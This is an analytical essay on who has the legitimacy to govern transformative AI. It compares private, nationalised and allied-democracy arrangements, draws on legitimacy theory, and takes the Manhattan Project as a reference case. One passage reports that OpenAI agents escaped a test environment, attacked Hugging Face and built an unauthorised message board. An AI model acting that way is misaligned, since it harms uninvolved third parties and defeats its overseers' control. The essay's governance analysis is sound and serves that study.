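# Legitimacy and Public-Private Collaboration in Governing Transformative AI: The Manhattan Project as a Reference Case

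## What does it mean to govern transformative AI through public-private collaboration?

In public-private collaboration on governing AI, a government and private companies share decisions about building and using the most capable AI systems. In the United States a handful of companies now make most of those decisions. Proposals for changing this range from light regulation to jointly run projects to a state-directed programme. People who favour strong state direction often point to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs with government money and private contractors.

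Much of the disagreement concerns legitimacy. In the normative sense, legitimacy is the right to make binding or far-reaching decisions for other people, while in the sociological sense it is people's belief that an institution has that right. A company or a ministry can have one without the other.

### The technology and the companies that build it

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. A system could meet this definition without matching people at everything they do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is instead defined by ability, as AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, give the example of a system that could replace any human remote worker, and they expect that development alone to match the industrial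 revolution in scale.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Barnett and Scher define it slightly differently, as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities. The difference could matter if a treaty or statute had to define the term.

This vocabulary became harder to follow on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the text. The definition clause, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, applies the new name to whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That includes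 spam filters, which are nowhere near superintelligence in the usual sense.

A frontier company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is one that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Its most valuable product is a set of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Some developers publish their weights, and any company with servers can then run the model and offer it to customers, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains.

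These systems can already do a lot without supervision. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Rebecca Gibbons reported in the defence magazine *War on the Rocks* in September 2026 that the agents sent over 70,000 messages and files using a message board they had created without permission. No human directed the individual steps, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). A mathematician at Anthropic has since claimed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, found while working with the company's Claude model. Nobody had verified the proof when Common Dreams published *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*.

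AI funding is overwhelmingly private. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The US government has committed a little over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, its flagship programme for applying AI to science, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an upper estimate of commitments that stretch years ahead, but the gap is about a hundredfold, so the private sum would still be much larger even if the estimate were well off.

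### Five decisions that someone has to make

A government can own an AI company without controlling its models, and vice versa. It helps to split control into five decision rights.

1. What to train. This covers the size and purpose of a model, its training data and the tests it must pass along the way. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, with the earlier ones making it inevitable.
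2. Where the weights are held. Someone has to choose the data centre, the guards and the security standard, and decide whether to publish the weights. Publication is practically irreversible.
3. Who gets access, and on what terms. Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to selected technology companies and to organisations responsible for critical software, because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws.
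4. When to release. This includes the power to delay a model, restrict it or withdraw it.
5. Who receives the profit.

Profit is the easiest of the five to separate from the others. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that the US government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, partly to secure a direct return for taxpayers, and that a January 2026 rule gives it a share of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China without any shareholding. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving the government 5% of their equity. A 5% shareholder would receive a share of the gains but could lose every contested vote. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions two instruments that explicitly separate profit from control: publicly held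 non-voting shares, which would pay citizens without giving them a say, and "golden shares", which would let a government veto a decision that threatened public safety and need not pay anything.

A formal right can also give its holder little control. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop the action in time to change the outcome, with accountability if they fail to. They argue that different parties currently hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure connecting them. A regulator with a legal veto over releases but no staff able to test a model, for example, would hold the fourth right but have almost no control.

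### From private firm to state agency

The table below shows who would typically hold each right under six arrangements. They are simplified types, and real cases straddle the rows.

| Arrangement | What to train | Where weights are held | Who gets access | When to release | Who receives the profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated firms | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm | Shareholders |
| Regulated firms | Firm, within general rules | Firm, to a required security standard | Firm, except for users the law excludes | Firm, after any required tests or notice | Shareholders, after tax |
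| Public-private partnership | Both, under a contract or joint board | Sites that both accept | Both, on agreed terms | Both | Both, in agreed shares |
| Soft nationalisation | Firm, subject to government direction | Firm, at sites the government approves | Government can demand access or exclude users | Government can delay or block | Mostly shareholders |
| Hard nationalisation | Government, as owner | Government | Government | Government | Treasury |
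| Government agency that builds AI | Agency | Agency | Agency | Agency | Treasury, if there is any profit |

The line between regulation and soft nationalisation is not sharp. A regulator normally sets rules in advance for every firm of a certain kind. Under soft nationalisation, a company stays privately owned but the state gains decision rights over it, so officials can decide particular cases. One possible instrument is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets the president require firms to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. Voluntary arrangements can also move towards soft nationalisation. A US order of June 2026 only encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before a release, but according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, several AI executives reportedly now think the government expects early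 access.

How a public-private partnership works depends almost entirely on its contract. The government and firms share funding, work, risk and decision rights, but a partner's say can range from equal representation on the board to a junior seat. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a partnership led by the United States and its allies that private developers would eventually join instead of training frontier models independently. Manufacturers could sell the partnership the most advanced chips first, or even exclusively. A firm that joined might remain legally private but have no practical way to leave.

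Hard nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of a company or its assets, gives the government nearly the same rights as it would have over an agency of its own. Unlike a new agency, a nationalised company comes with working models and experienced researchers, but the researchers may resign and the former owners will want compensation. Kim's example of a new agency is the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the country created to expand public control over electricity in the region after Congress rejected Henry Ford's bid for government factories and a dam on the Tennessee River.

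Two further terms each cover more than one category in the table. A state-led project is a government-directed programme to develop advanced AI, regardless of who owns the facilities or employs the staff. The government could run it through a partnership, a nationalised company or an agency, or through private firms if it has enough power over them.

Centralisation means merging several AI development projects into one. It often accompanies state control but does not require it. Belfield's partnership would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a government project could monopolise the computing power needed for frontier training, which would effectively ban rivals without literal nationalisation. Market forces alone might also centralise development. Altman reportedly described a scenario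 to OpenAI staff in which one developer gains so much economic power from its self-improving AI that the developer stops supplying computing capacity to everyone else (The Information, as relayed by Inc. Russia).

### What the word "nationalisation" hides

The leading American disputes of 2026 concerned access and release, but public argument still tends to treat ownership as the main choice. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, says that a technology he likens to a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left to oligarchs. Adam Thierer takes the opposite side in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treating calls for central management or public ownership as a reflexive response to every major technology.

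Anthropic had already supplied Claude for government and classified use, subject to two red lines: no mass domestic surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits. Anthropic lost its contract, and the department designated the company a "supply chain risk", a step the courts have deemed unlawful, as Gibbons reports. The dispute was about the terms of access, and changing the company's owners would not by itself have settled which military uses were acceptable.

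The dispute a few months later over Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, concerned release. The government directed a temporary restriction on access to the model because officials believed that someone had found a way around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. According to The Cairo Review, cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the decision, and it remains unclear who had the authority to make it. The government thus exercised something close to a veto over the company without taking ownership of it.

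China is a useful check on this because its government has far more leverage over private firms. The Cairo Review describes its approach as "state steering", in which officials shape companies through model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and administrative guidance, while the companies stay formally private. A full takeover might drive away the engineers and slow the experimentation that made these firms valuable. China's leading AI companies have much the same ownership as America's, but the state holds more of the decision rights, which places them further down the table.

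Ownership still matters because an owner can usually replace the management and decides whatever law and contract leave open, which is a great deal in a field this new. Formal seizure would also raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that a temporary access restriction may avoid. So it makes sense to ask which of the five rights a government wants, and whether it could get them some other way, before asking about ownership.

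### The Manhattan Project enters the debate

The phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" caught on in 2024, through Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government-led AGI project and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation that Congress establish a "Manhattan Project-like program". Gibbons recounts that by February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order (The White House, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025), and officials have compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. Yet Genesis is a scientific research programme in which universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects and companies lead 19, so people now use the same comparison for undertakings that have very little in common.

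The first question in comparing transformative AI to the Manhattan Project is who is entitled to make decisions about it. Gibbons points out that the heads of frontier companies have no democratic mandate, whereas a president is elected and can be impeached. It is less clear that an election in one country can authorise a decision that affects people in every other country.

The Manhattan Project also raises questions about how the wartime government divided the work with its contractors, who authorised and checked the project, and whether building AI is similar enough to building a bomb for any of this history to apply.

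Barnett and Scher, who would rather build the capacity for an international halt, rate a US national project as low in the risk of misuse but high in the risks of war, authoritarian lock-in and loss of control over AI. They rate lightly regulated private development as high in the risks of misuse and loss of control, and moderate in the risks of war and authoritarian lock-in. If these ratings are right, moving development from companies to the state would mostly trade the risk of misuse for greater risks of war and authoritarian lock-in, while the risk of losing control would remain high.

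## Who has the right to decide about transformative AI?

Whether a company head or a president has the right to make decisions about transformative AI depends on what gives anyone that right. Political theorists have studied this question mostly for governments and international bodies such as the World Trade Organization, so their answers need some adjustment to apply to a company that trains AI models.

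### Having the right and seeming to have it

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines legitimacy in the normative sense as a right to issue rules and try to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience or rewarding obedience. If an institution has this right, the people subject to its rules have a "content-independent" reason to follow them, meaning one that holds whatever they think of the particular rule. For example, someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has such a reason to follow even the ones she thinks are useless. Other people within the institution's reach have at least a reason not to interfere.

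Frontier companies fit Buchanan and Keohane's definition awkwardly, because a company that releases a model gives the public no rule to obey. But the company does want governments, rivals and protesters not to interfere while it makes decisions that affect people far beyond its customers. The dispute over private control is mostly about whether companies are entitled to this non-interference, which is the weaker half of the definition.

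Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, first treats legitimacy sociologically, as a belief that leads people to comply with policies they dislike, even when they could easily avoid punishment. Without this belief, a free society would have an ineffective government or turn into a police state. Scharpf infers that the need for justification rises with the stakes, so a policy that significantly interferes with life, liberty or property needs stronger arguments than one that makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

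He uses this to explain why, for decades, hardly anyone asked whether the European Union's institutions were legitimate. Most of its policies did not seem to threaten interests that people cared much about. The question became prominent once European policy reached into security, employment and welfare. AI companies could go through something similar. People's tolerance of a company's chatbot is weak evidence that they would accept the same company's decision to automate their occupation.

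Opinion polls can only measure sociological legitimacy. If most of a country's respondents said that the government should control AI, that would be evidence that company control lacks sociological legitimacy there, but the government might still have no right to take over. Poll results also depend on wording, because "regulate", "control" and "own" describe different arrangements.

### Authorisation, procedure and results

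Scharpf divides the usual arguments for democratic legitimacy into two kinds. Input legitimacy is government by the people, in which decisions respond to the preferences of those who must live with them. Output legitimacy is government for the people, in which policies solve common problems effectively.

Majority rule can bind only the members of a political community, and Scharpf points out that not every group of people is one. A vote of all the world's AI users, for instance, would not obviously bind the people who lost it. Elections also do not reliably turn voters' preferences into the common good, because campaigns are a poor setting for finding out what is true.

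Output legitimacy requires both a government that can act and safeguards that stop it from abusing its power, such as independent courts and a bill of rights. But more safeguards usually mean more people with a veto, which makes it harder for the government to act. Scharpf contrasts Britain, where a government with a majority meets few obstacles, with Germany, where multiple vetoes have made reform very difficult.

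Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argues that this leaves out the process that turns preferences into policies. She calls the missing part throughput legitimacy and judges it by whether decision-makers work efficiently, answer for their decisions, give citizens access to information and let organised groups outside government influence the result. She describes this as governing with the people.

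Suppose a company wants to release a model that is unusually good at biology and might help someone design a pathogen. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people the pathogen could infect, or their representatives, authorised the release. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the company disclosed its test results, listened to outside biologists and named somebody who would answer for a mistake. Output legitimacy depends on whether the release did more good than harm, which may take years to settle.

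A release could pass one of these tests and fail the others. The company might follow an exemplary process without authority from anyone outside the company, or it might release the model recklessly and get lucky. Scharpf thinks democracies can trade off input and output legitimacy to some extent, but that strength in one cannot fully make up for a deficit in the other. Good procedure seems even less able to stand alone, because people can learn from a thorough safety report what risk they face and still have no say in it.

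### A standard for institutions without an electorate

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund, which affect people everywhere but have no electorate of their own. Frontier AI developers are in the same position, although they are not multilateral bodies and do not claim to govern.

The traditional standard of legitimacy for international bodies is the consent of states. Buchanan and Keohane reject it because many states violate their own citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on. Counting only the consent of democratic states is better, but a weak democracy may have little real choice about joining an institution that dominates the world economy. Officials also have so much discretion that voters' influence on any particular decision may be nominal. In addition, a democracy answers to its own citizens but not to the other people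 its decisions harm. A global democracy would fix that last problem in principle, but no worldwide political community exists to run one.

They instead propose the Complex Standard, which first requires the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. Their consent is a strong presumption, not an absolute requirement, because a democracy waging an unjust war should not be able to delegitimise an institution by objecting to it.

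The second part concerns conduct. The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would provide significantly more. It must also have integrity, meaning no glaring gap between what it does and the procedures and goals it professes. Their example of a failure of integrity is the United Nations programme that let Iraq, while under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the UN's own overseers were accused of ignoring its accountability procedures.

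The third part concerns knowledge. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether an institution meets the conditions on conduct, because insiders have better information. So the institution must provide the information outsiders need to judge it, publicly justify its more controversial policies, and allow people to challenge the terms of its accountability. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that refuses to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic inspect the car. The buyer does not know what is wrong with the car but can reasonably assume the worst.

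Their analysis of accountability is probably the most useful part for AI. Accountability requires standards for the decision-maker to meet, information for the people who apply those standards, and some ability for those people to penalize the decision-maker for falling short. An institution can meet all three conditions and still answer to the wrong people. The World Bank, they say, has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donor countries, which does little for the people its rules affect.

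Buchanan and Keohane weigh the conditions on conduct together, so an institution can fall short on one and still deserve support if it is able and willing to improve and the alternatives are worse. They deliberately make legitimacy easier to achieve than justice, because someone who supports only perfectly just institutions will have none to work with.

### The argument against private control

The case against leaving decisions about transformative AI to companies has four steps.

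1. These decisions impose grave risks on people who have not consented to them.
2. Anyone who makes decisions of that kind needs public authorisation.
3. Company leaders answer to investors and boards, and the public has not authorised them.
4. So company leaders lack the right to make these decisions.

Haydn Belfield makes a similar argument in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He says that corporate projects face significant legitimacy problems "after a certain stage of development", because a private actor would then be making decisions that could affect all of humanity, with little guarantee of sharing the benefits widely. The qualification matters because most decisions AI companies make today are far less serious.

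Nobody disputes that most people have not consented to AI development, so the first step depends on what counts as "grave". Airlines fly over houses and chemical plants operate near towns without asking each resident. People can also die because of delay, if an AI system would have helped to find a treatment sooner, and those patients have not consented to the delay either. Some AI decisions differ because the possible harm is larger and harder to undo. The first step is therefore convincing for the publication of a dangerous model's weights, but not for a routine product update. Someone who thinks advanced AI will turn out to be an ordinary technology can reasonably reject the argument at this step.

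The second step cannot mean that everyone must agree, because then no risky activity would ever be permissible. It makes more sense as a requirement that elected institutions approve the decision or give someone else the authority to make it. Scharpf's sliding scale supports this, since a threat to life calls for the strongest justification available. But his discussion of central banks also shows how indirect the authorisation can be. Unelected central bankers set interest rates that can cost people their jobs. Legislation normally specifies what they are supposed to achieve and by what means, and a later majority can overrule them or end their independence. (The European Central Bank is more insulated, because its mandate sits in treaties that every member state would have to agree to change.)

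No comparable law defines the purpose of a frontier company's models. A legislature could still intervene, which gives it part of the control it has over a central bank. But withdrawing permission does very little good after an irreversible act. If the central-bank model is what makes unelected power acceptable, the most dangerous AI decisions would need authorisation beforehand.

A more radical version of the second step comes from the philosophy of privatisation. Cordelli's *The Privatized State* argues that a government cannot rule legitimately if it outsources prisons, welfare offices, warfare and financial regulation to private bodies. She describes privatisation as a return to what earlier philosophers called a state of nature, in which people live without a common political authority. Stilz's *Book Review* of the work reports that Cordelli sees a deep failure of democratic legitimacy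 and wants constitutional limits on the practice. Cordelli's argument differs from most criticism of privatisation, much of which is conventional policy analysis, as Volokh (2026) observes in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*. Her objection to a private prison would still apply if the prison turned out to be better run, whereas an objection based on policy analysis would not.

Her argument does not transfer directly to frontier AI, because it concerns functions that governments had and gave away, and training large language models was never a government function. It does apply when a company starts doing the state's work, for example if officials use a private model to decide who gets welfare payments and the company's training choices effectively settle the hard cases. It also gives reason to doubt that a public-private partnership will solve the legitimacy problem. If the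 problem is that public power is delegated to private bodies, a government contract may make it worse by giving the company more of that power.

The third step is true within limits. Company leaders are accountable to somebody, since boards can dismiss chief executives and investors can withhold money. The World Bank comparison fits them well because the people who can penalize them are not the people who bear the risk. Belfield adds that market competition, shareholders and limited cash push companies to deploy quickly, while the companies need not pay for the harm they do to others. Customers can leave, but a model may injure people who are not customers. A company might address this by writing a public mission into its charter or giving board seats to people with no shares. That would reduce investors' control, but the company would still be choosing its own overseers.

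If the first three steps hold, the fourth follows only for the decisions they cover. The argument largely leaves open who should receive the profit and who should train small models that threaten nobody. It also doesn't establish that governments have the right to decide, because they have to pass the same tests.

### What the companies can say in reply

Companies can point out that they act within laws made by elected bodies. A legislature that objected to private AI development could forbid it. On this view, the public has already authorised what companies do, just as it authorises people to open restaurants or write software.

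The strength of this reply depends on what the legislature has considered. If a parliament debates frontier AI and chooses to leave it alone, it has made a decision that citizens can punish at the next election, but if it has never considered the question, it has authorised very little. Buchanan and Keohane similarly argue that it is inadequate to treat the public as having consented, in some very general way, to whatever civil servants do. Ignorance was a real problem until recently because, according to Belfield, governments learned about a new frontier model only when its developer announced it publicly or chose to tell them in advance.

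Explicit permission is possible, and he sketches how it might develop. The government would first require companies to report large training runs, later to submit risk assessments, and eventually to obtain approval before starting. Regulators already require approval for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Unlike a company relying on the absence of a prohibition, a company with a permit for a particular training run could say that a public authority had examined and accepted the risks.

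A different reply is that companies do not need authorisation. On this view, people in a free society do not need permission to invent things, and whoever wants to stop them has to justify it. The inventors of the printing press had no mandate. If all innovations that might change society had to wait for a public decision, incumbents with political influence would block many of them.

Scharpf discusses an argument of this type made by some German scholars about European markets. They hold that free movement of goods, services, capital and persons is a basic human right, so European policies that protect it need no further democratic approval. He thinks this argument is fairly easy to refute. Opening up protected markets increased some people's liberty, but it also took value from established producers, and liberalising monopoly services destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs even where consumers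 gained. The people who lost out still had a claim to a justification, even if the policy was called a liberty.

The freedom to invent has the same limit. It is very strong when the inventor and willing customers carry the risk, and weakens as more of the risk falls on others. Few people think the approval rules for rockets and dangerous pathogens violate a basic freedom. The reply still matters because it puts the burden of proof on the regulator in ordinary cases. It would be a mistake to require authorisation for all AI research based on an argument about its most dangerous uses.

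The most promising reply is that companies must answer to the public, but that liability and regulation can make them do so. People can sue a company that harms them, and the prospect of large damages gives it a reason to be careful. Courts set the standard and impose the penalty, and a lawsuit can force a company to make internal documents public. Regulators can set standards in advance and check that companies meet them, and neither approach requires the government to own or run anything.

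Liability works best when harms are moderate and traceable to a cause. A company cannot pay damages beyond what it owns or can insure, so it has too little reason to avoid a catastrophe that would cost far more. In the worst cases there might be no functioning court, or nobody left to sue. Regulators can act before the harm, but they face the used-car problem, since the company knows much more about its model than anyone else does. Buchanan and Keohane's remedy is to have many independent groups collect information. Insiders cannot predict which fragments somebody will eventually piece together, so they have a reason to behave even though no single outsider knows as much as they do. Journalists, academic researchers and independent testing organisations could have this effect on AI companies if the companies had to give them enough access.

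So the argument against private control succeeds against companies that decide alone, but it does not rule out a private company that trains models under rules made by elected bodies, with independent tests and a regulator that can stop a release. Whether such a regulator would have the knowledge and courage to use its powers is a hard practical question.

### Results so far

A company with no mandate might still defend itself by its results. Several events of 2026 are relevant to that defence, and most make it harder.

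One is the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a small real example of the first step of the argument, because Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of an experiment. The order of events also matters, because a board or an investor cannot hold managers to account for something the managers do not yet know about. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

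OpenAI's response afterwards was better. It paused part of its training for two weeks, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack on the same day as OpenAI's own. This response is close to what Schmidt means by throughput legitimacy, though it came after the damage.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's own safety rules. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

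Anthropic announced the new rule openly instead of quietly breaking the old one, and Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to be able to revise their goals, so it would be unfair to call this a simple breach of integrity in their sense. One can also reasonably argue that a careful developer achieves little by stopping while less careful ones carry on. But the people whom the pledge was meant to protect had no part in withdrawing it. A safety commitment that a company can cancel when competition makes it burdensome is a statement of present intentions, and it offers the least protection in a close race, when people are likely to need it most.

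By September some company leaders were themselves asking for outside checks. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In October, witnesses from the companies and recently departed employees appeared at a New York City Council hearing on AI risk.

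A company cannot easily maintain that its internal controls are sufficient while its chief executive asks for external ones. The request may be self-serving, since large companies can afford to comply with rules that would cripple a smaller rival, and a call for global cooperation commits them to nothing if nobody expects it to happen. Embedded evaluators would supply information, one of the elements of accountability, and perhaps help to define standards, but they could not penalize a company that ignored them unless a law or contract gave them that power. The accord that several companies signed at the White House in late September is also voluntary.

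### Would an elected government do better?

A national government has an advantage on the input side because voters can remove it, which gives officials a reason to care about citizens who own no shares and buy no AI products. It can also pass a law that sets out what an AI programme is for, who runs it and how to end it, which would give the programme the kind of authority a central bank has. None of this helps a government that does not hold free elections. On Buchanan and Keohane's view, a state that systematically violates its citizens' rights cannot confer legitimacy on an AI project.

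Even in a democracy, many steps can separate voters from a decision about AI. People choose a president based on the economy, immigration, character and much else, so winning an election gives a president almost no mandate on whether to train a particular model. An official several levels down may make that decision. Elections also come every few years, while a new generation of models can arrive within months. A specific statute and regular legislative oversight would bring these decisions closer to voters, though legislators would need to understand what they were overseeing.

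Secrecy makes this worse, though governments have good reasons to keep some AI work secret, above all the model weights. Belfield ranks a national project as the most secure option because a government can impose strict vetting and physical protection. But the same measures keep out the journalists, researchers and campaigners whom Buchanan and Keohane rely on to discover misconduct, and the Manhattan Project showed how far a democracy can take such secrecy. Buchanan and Keohane favour a strong presumption of openness. They argue that public debate can correct the harms of too much transparency, but that the public cannot respond democratically to what unaccountable officials do in secret.

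That reasoning needs an exception for AI, because public debate cannot recover stolen model weights. The exception covers little beyond technical secrets. A government could keep a model's weights and security arrangements secret while telling the public that the programme exists, what its legal limits are and who may approve a release.

Secrecy can also lead a government to make decisions that are bad by its own standards. Belfield says it contributed to Cold War panics such as the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap", which encouraged arms racing. He suggests a culture of internal debate, protection for whistleblowers, and oversight by Congress and the courts. These measures would improve a national project's procedures, but they would all be internal to one country.

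The exclusion of foreigners is harder to fix. A democratic government is supposed to serve its own people, and Buchanan and Keohane consider its tendency to disregard everyone else a deep flaw from any moral standpoint that gives weight to all human beings. The flaw is tolerable for most policies because most of their effects are domestic, but the effects of transformative AI would cross borders. A national project could put people in other countries out of work, or give one state a decisive military advantage over the rest, and none of the people affected abroad would have a vote. In this respect an elected government is much like a company, because the leaders of both answer to a group that leaves out most of the people at risk.

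### A group of allied democracies

If one country's electorate is too narrow a group to decide about transformative AI, the electorates of several countries might be better. Belfield uses seven criteria to compare a private project, a national project and a US-led partnership with democratic allies. In the table, 1 is the best rank and 3 is the worst.

| Criterion | What it means | Private | National | US-led allied |
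|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People accept the process as fair, appropriate or right, and it spreads the benefits widely | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Physical, personnel and computer security are good enough to prevent theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody deploys the AI until rigorous tests have shown it to be safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | There is no harmful race that encourages shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
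| Peaceful | The project does not run an excessive risk of instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Those in charge are unlikely to use the AI unethically, for instance to concentrate power | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | The project has a sufficient chance of actually happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project comes first on five criteria and last on feasibility. The other two are closer than people on either side tend to suggest. The national project beats the private one on legitimacy, security and safety, and loses to it on the remaining four. The ranks add up to 16 for each, against 10 for the allied project, but these sums mean little because ranks do not show how large the differences are. Someone who thinks war is the greatest danger should weigh the criteria differently from someone who mainly fears an accident.

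These are Belfield's judgements, not measurements, and he does not claim that they settle the debate. One of them seems to contradict Barnett and Scher, who rate a national project as low in misuse risk, while he ranks it worst. The disagreement is probably about how they define misuse. Belfield includes a government turning AI against its own democracy, while Barnett and Scher list authoritarian lock-in as a separate risk.

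Belfield's definition of legitimacy also combines three issues that are worth separating. Whether people accept a process is a sociological question, whether it is fair is a normative one, and whether it spreads the benefits depends on its results. A popular project that shared its profits generously could do well on this definition while imposing risks that nobody had authorised. Belfield partly guards against this by adding that the changes AI brings may be profound enough to require democratic consent.

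He ranks the allied project first because several democratically accountable governments would form it. They would have to share evidence and argue with each other, which should make it harder for one leader to do something reckless in secret. Yet he also expects the US government to make the final decisions. It would inform or consult allies and companies, but they would have no formal decision rights. The allies could complain or leave. If so, most of the extra electorates would be represented in name only, because the US government would control the project.

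The ability to leave is more useful to some allies than to others. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan all have firms that the AI chip supply chain needs, so the United States would have reason to listen to them. But Belfield notes that the East Asian allies also rely on the United States for their defence against China, and the main incentive he proposes for joining is access to advanced chips. A country that would lose its protection or its chips by staying out has not joined very freely. Buchanan and Keohane make this objection to treating a weak state's membership of the WTO as real consent, and it applies at least as strongly here.

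Giving allies a vote would increase the project's input legitimacy but slow it down. Belfield mentions consensus, simple majority voting and votes weighted by financial contribution, and says that each risks either gridlock or the US government being outvoted. This is Scharpf's trade-off between vetoes and effective action, and it is especially troubling when a project may need to stop a dangerous model quickly. One way around it would be to let any major partner delay a release but require several to agree before it goes ahead. The United States might well refuse to join on those terms.

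Scharpf suggests judging an international agreement by whether it serves a country's voters better than no agreement would. This is fairer than asking whether it matches the deal they would have written for themselves, which voters in an allied country could not reasonably expect. An allied project might pass Scharpf's test easily, even with a junior role for every country but the United States, if the alternative were a purely American project or an unregulated race between companies.

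An alliance that built transformative AI could not confine the consequences to its members. Indians, Brazilians and Nigerians would live with the results, as would the Chinese, whose government might see the project as a threat. This makes the alliance different from the smaller groups that Scharpf recommends when European states cannot all agree on a policy. Those groups adopt a policy by consensus and apply it only to themselves, which is legitimate because the states that stay out remain free of it.

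Belfield suggests sharing redacted risk assessments and test results with adversaries to reassure them, and the alliance could at least publish much of this material. It could also give foreign governments and independent groups a formal chance to object before a major release, and commit to answering them publicly. These steps would meet much of Buchanan and Keohane's demand for justification and challenge, but outsiders would still have no way to penalize the alliance for going ahead over their objections.

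## How did government and private firms share the work of the Manhattan Project?

The federal government paid for the Manhattan Project, owned its main plants and decided what they were for, but companies and universities did most of the work under contract. In this arrangement, now called "government-owned, contractor-operated", the state owns the land, buildings, equipment and product, and a private body supplies the managers and staff. The government thus led the project through partnerships in which the partners had very unequal shares of the decisions.

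### From a letter to an Army programme

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted. It warned that uranium might make an extremely powerful bomb and that Germany might be working on one. Roosevelt replied on 19 October and set up a small advisory committee (Department of Energy, 2010). According to the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project*, he approved uranium research because he believed the country could not risk letting Hitler alone have such a weapon.

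Over the next two years physicists found two possible bomb materials. One was uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form. The other was plutonium, a new element that forms when uranium absorbs neutrons inside a reactor, then called a "pile".

In June 1941 Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) under Vannevar Bush, an engineer. It mostly contracted research to universities and companies instead of building its own laboratories. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences recommended a vigorous effort on uranium in November 1941, and its chairman urged the same for plutonium in December. The OSRD then sponsored an intensive plutonium programme centred on the University of Chicago, whose part of the work went by the cover name Metallurgical Laboratory.

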